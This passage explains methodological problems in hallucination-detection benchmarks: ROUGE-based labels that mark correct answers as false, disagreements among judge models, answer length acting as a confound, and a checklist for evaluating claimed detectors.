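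Real detectors also have information that the theorem leaves out, such as token probabilities, activations and search results. Semantic entropy, for instance, needs no labelled errors and often does much better than guessing. The positive theorem is equally far from practice, because its detector eventually gets a label for every statement and never has to generalise to a new one. It is still unknown how many labelled errors a detector needs, or how mistakes in the labels affect it.

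Li and colleagues show how much results in this kind of theory can depend on clean data. They describe a collection in which each world has exactly one false statement. A learner that sees only true statements can identify the world. But if one example may be wrong, an adversary can show the learner every statement, and the learner cannot tell which one is false. This result is about identifying the true language rather than detecting hallucinations.

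### Labels that mark correct answers as false

Many studies label answers as right or wrong by comparing them with a short reference. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer to get P and by the length of the reference to get R, and the score is

2PR/(P + R)

Studies often label an answer as hallucinated if its word-overlap F1 score against the reference answer is below 0.3 or 0.5. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", one of the answer's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29. This correct answer would be labelled a hallucination at either cut-off.

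Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how such labels affect published results. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer questions from three datasets, then scored the same detectors twice, once with ROUGE labels at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with labels from GPT-4o mini. The table gives average AUROCs. EigenScore, one of the detectors, measures how much the model's activations vary between sampled answers.

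| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, GPT labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, GPT labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

The largest drop for any detector on a single dataset was with Mistral, where the perplexity detector's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop, but they divide by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%. Results for Llama changed much less, and two of the three detectors in the table did slightly better with the new labels.

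GPT-4o mini's labels are more accurate than ROUGE's but far from perfect. Three people checked 200 answers, including many on which the two methods disagreed. They confirmed 40% of the hallucinations ROUGE had marked and 74% of those GPT-4o mini had marked. Because the sample favoured disputed answers, both methods are probably more accurate on ordinary answers than these figures suggest.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found that a judge model's instructions can matter more than its ability. A judge can be told to mark everything the reference doesn't support, or only what is false. The two standards lead to different labels when a correct answer adds a true detail that the short reference lacks.

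The team labelled 900 answers by hand for factual correctness and compared the labels with those from seven judge models. When told to look for unsupported content, GPT-5.4 marked 297 of 300 answers from Mistral 7B as hallucinated, although the human annotator had marked only 153. When told to look for contradictions and false details, it wrongly marked 40 correct answers and missed 17 false ones. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved much the same under both instructions. The second instruction didn't help every judge, as Llama 3 8B missed 117 of the 153 false answers with it.

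Tuning the ROUGE cut-off did not solve the problem. The cut-offs that agreed best with the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5. At those levels ROUGE mostly made the opposite mistake, marking false answers as correct.

### How well answer length does alone

Extra words lower the ROUGE score of a correct answer, so labels based on ROUGE favour any detector that responds to length. Janiak and colleagues found that EigenScore correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Part of EigenScore's success under ROUGE may therefore have come from flagging long answers.

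Answer length also helped predict errors under the GPT-4o mini labels, since wrong answers tended to be longer. With five worked examples in the prompt, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. The average length of several sampled answers reached 0.72 and 0.71. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of sampled answers, reached 0.77 and 0.73, so for Mistral it beat average length by only 0.02.

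Some benchmarks make it much easier to detect hallucinations from answer length alone. In HaluEval, most correct answers are short names and most hallucinated ones are long sentences. According to *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), length alone has an AUROC of 0.97 on 10,000 HaluEval answers. When the researchers kept equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers at every length, the AUROC fell to 0.50, which is chance level, but only 1,108 answers were left.

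Word choice, as well as length, can help identify hallucinated answers. On HaluBench, a larger collection that includes HaluEval, a simple classifier reached 0.84 using only the words of the answer, without the question, the source document or any model's activations. The probes that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on a sample from HaluBench averaged 0.88, so word choice could account for much of their success.

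### A checklist for judging a claimed detector

1. Find out who or what labelled the answers, and whether a true detail missing from the reference counts as an error. Ask for a check against human labels. With 200 randomly chosen answers and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Labelling mistakes unrelated to the detector's scores pull its AUROC towards 0.5. If a tenth of the answers in each group belong in the other, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to have 0.82. Mistakes related to length can instead raise the score.

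2. Look for the base rate, and for precision at the rate expected in use, since precision falls as hallucinations become rarer.

3. Check that the test includes topics and question types absent from the detector's training data. Probes often transfer poorly between tasks, so a random split of one dataset is not enough.

4. Ask for a separate AUROC on errors that the model repeats across samples, along with their share of all errors and the rule for deciding that two answers agree. The number of cases matters too. With 100 repeated errors and 100 correct answers, an AUROC of 0.80 is uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction.

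5. Compare the detector with answer length and with a classifier that sees only the answer's words, on the same test set. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any result within 0.05 of their text-only baseline. If a trivial baseline scores highly, repeat the test on answers matched for length, or on answers that the model wrote freely.
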